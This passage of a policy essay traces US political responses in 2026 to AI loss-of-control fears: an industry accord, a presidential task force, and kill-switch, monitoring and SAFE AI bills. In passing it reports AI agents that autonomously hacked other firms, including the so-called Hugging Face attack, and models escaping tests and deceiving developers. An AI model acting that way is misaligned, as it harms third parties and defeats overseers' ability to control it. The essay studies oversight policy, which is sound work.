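Government leaders were unmoved. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress should not "smother American innovation" and signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the elections. On 14 September Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and compared it to the Russia investigation and his impeachments. He also argued against slowing down, saying that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

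John Kennedy of Louisiana, who had asked about a "berserk wing" of the AI community in 2023, now had his own kill-switch bill, which would give control of the switch to the companies rather than the government. He planned to seek unanimous consent for it on 16 September because he thought passing a broader AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), published by the news site Broadband Breakfast the next day, reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

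### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks after the hoax post, Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether they work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. The accord left open whether Congress might later turn these steps into law.

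The wording of the commitments went further than the administration's 2025 policy. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes a promise to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, and another to give oversight staff enough power to keep models from hacking into technical systems. These promises concern what a model does inside the company, which release approval does not cover. The White House's July 2025 plan had left models that act against their developers out of its testing priorities, but fourteen months later the president signed a document about them.

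Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. He told reporters that he expected people to use frontier models for good. "And when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them," he said, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would do it. His remarks still treated the danger as people misusing AI, even though the accord dealt with models that misbehave without being told to.

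Amodei, standing with the other executives, said that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". That day, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president had praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that it made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI. Researchers had used the word for the systems they feared most, and it now covered ordinary chatbots as well, so anyone warning an official about superintelligence will first have to explain which kind they mean.

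### A spy chief and the auditors

The following weekend Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026)). It has four members and coordinates Washington's work on AI (Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026)). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December the Force had told frontier developers to hire their outside safety auditors by 31 December. This set a government deadline for what had been a company's promise to have someone check its models' alignment.

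The arrangement makes some sense because Clayton can see classified reports on foreign AI, and the agencies under him know how to guard secrets and investigate intrusions. He also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission during Trump's first term, so he knows the system the accord is modeled on, in which public companies use internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to account for their money.

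But intelligence officials are used to looking for adversaries, and a misaligned model has no adversary behind it. Much of what the auditors need to examine is how a company trains its models and how much unsupervised work it gives them. According to the Associated Press, the accord sends the auditors' reports to the company's own board. A chairman whose agencies work in secret has little reason to make companies publish them. This is a fair example of the secrecy that some people warned a security framing would bring, although neither the accord nor the Force requires the exceptional powers that securitization theorists have in mind.

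### The bills of November and December

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a full discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Jacobs complained that AI companies were setting their own rules while their models were escaping from tests and hacking other firms. Beyer cited recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, of Utah, the bill's one Republican sponsor, supported it without mentioning runaway AI. She said only that companies should show they had "done their homework" and let outsiders check it.

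Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Trahan had by then revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table shows what these and earlier bills would do about loss of control.

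| Bill | Provisions that bear on loss of control | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), 2025 | Federal tests, with findings on self-replication, scheming and automated AI development | A new federal testing programme |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | A compulsory off switch; shutdown orders after a loss of control | Department of Homeland Security |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Safety plans that cover internal use; loss of control and deception of the developer count as critical incidents | Commerce Department and licensed private assessors |
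| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, 2026 | Tracking of AI systems that develop other AI systems | CAISI |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Approval before any release | Commerce Department, with independent assessors |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 draft | Tests before internal use; minimum human oversight; limits on the growth of abilities; liability for unintended actions | CAISI and the commerce secretary |

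The SAFE draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities, or limit the computing and other resources that go into them. It could also require the developer to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues concluded that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues considered the most dangerous route to a loss of control.

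Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. According to Duball, plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack were already arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously.

The draft's main defect is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately. Companies were also offering Congress alternatives, and in October Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Anthropic had long argued that a leading developer could use its standing in Washington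 to win strong safety rules, and its draft makes that argument harder to believe.

None of the bills had become law by 4 December. Democrats will control Congress from January, which improves the prospects of the bills with Democratic sponsors. But Trump has opposed federal legislation on AI and could veto them.

### Which explanation fits the dates

The incidents best explain the urgency. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within days of the July attack. Schiff, Jacobs, Beyer, Hawley and Blumenthal all cited rogue agents in explaining why Congress had to act now. No public warning before 2026 had included a named company whose systems an AI agent had attacked on its own.

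But the incidents cannot explain how loss of control first got into legislation. S. 2938 and California's law both date from 2025, and Steinhauser praised the House draft's attention to the subject in June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Several members who led the response in July and September had heard the warning years earlier, and the incidents mostly gave them an audience. Lieu had signed the extinction statement, Blumenthal and Hawley had questioned Bengio and Russell, and Schiff had been hearing about it from constituents.

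The insiders' warnings explain the burst of activity in September, since Solender dates it from the week they spoke out. The warnings also influenced the newest bills. An attack on a company's servers is a reason to require an off switch or incident reports, but a less obvious reason to limit how quickly AI may improve. The 1,300 signatories had raised such limits in July, and the SAFE draft would allow them. However, insiders had been warning since 2023 with much less effect, so the incidents were probably much of the reason they were heard in 2026. The attack and Coxon's resignation were only about two months apart, so nobody can separate the two influences cleanly.

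The case that earlier security framing was a cause is weaker. Trahan is the only lawmaker whose own explanation shows concern about misuse leading to a bill that also covered loss of control. If years of hearing about weapons had been enough, Romney and his colleagues would have been the most likely to include loss of control in 2024, but they left it out. The administration was just as attentive to weapons and rivals in 2025, but it did not instruct CAISI to test for loss of control.

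Security framing did more to shape the response once members of Congress were alarmed. Officials already had a testing body, a legal tool for restricting models, and departments used to handling cyberattacks, and they used them. Export controls became a form of release approval, Homeland Security would hold the power to order a shutdown, and the Director of National Intelligence took charge of the companies' promises. Amodei had expected that practice in dealing with misuse would give governments institutions they could later use to address loss of control, and to that extent he was right.

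Those institutions are suited to the form of the danger that Hawley and Blumenthal described to their leaders, in which AI agents break into computer systems. They are less suited to dealing with a company that hands its research to AI systems step by step, without breaking any law or attacking anyone. Of the bills before Congress, only the SAFE draft would let officials limit that handover, and a member who fears rogue agents mainly as hackers has little reason to insist on keeping the clause.
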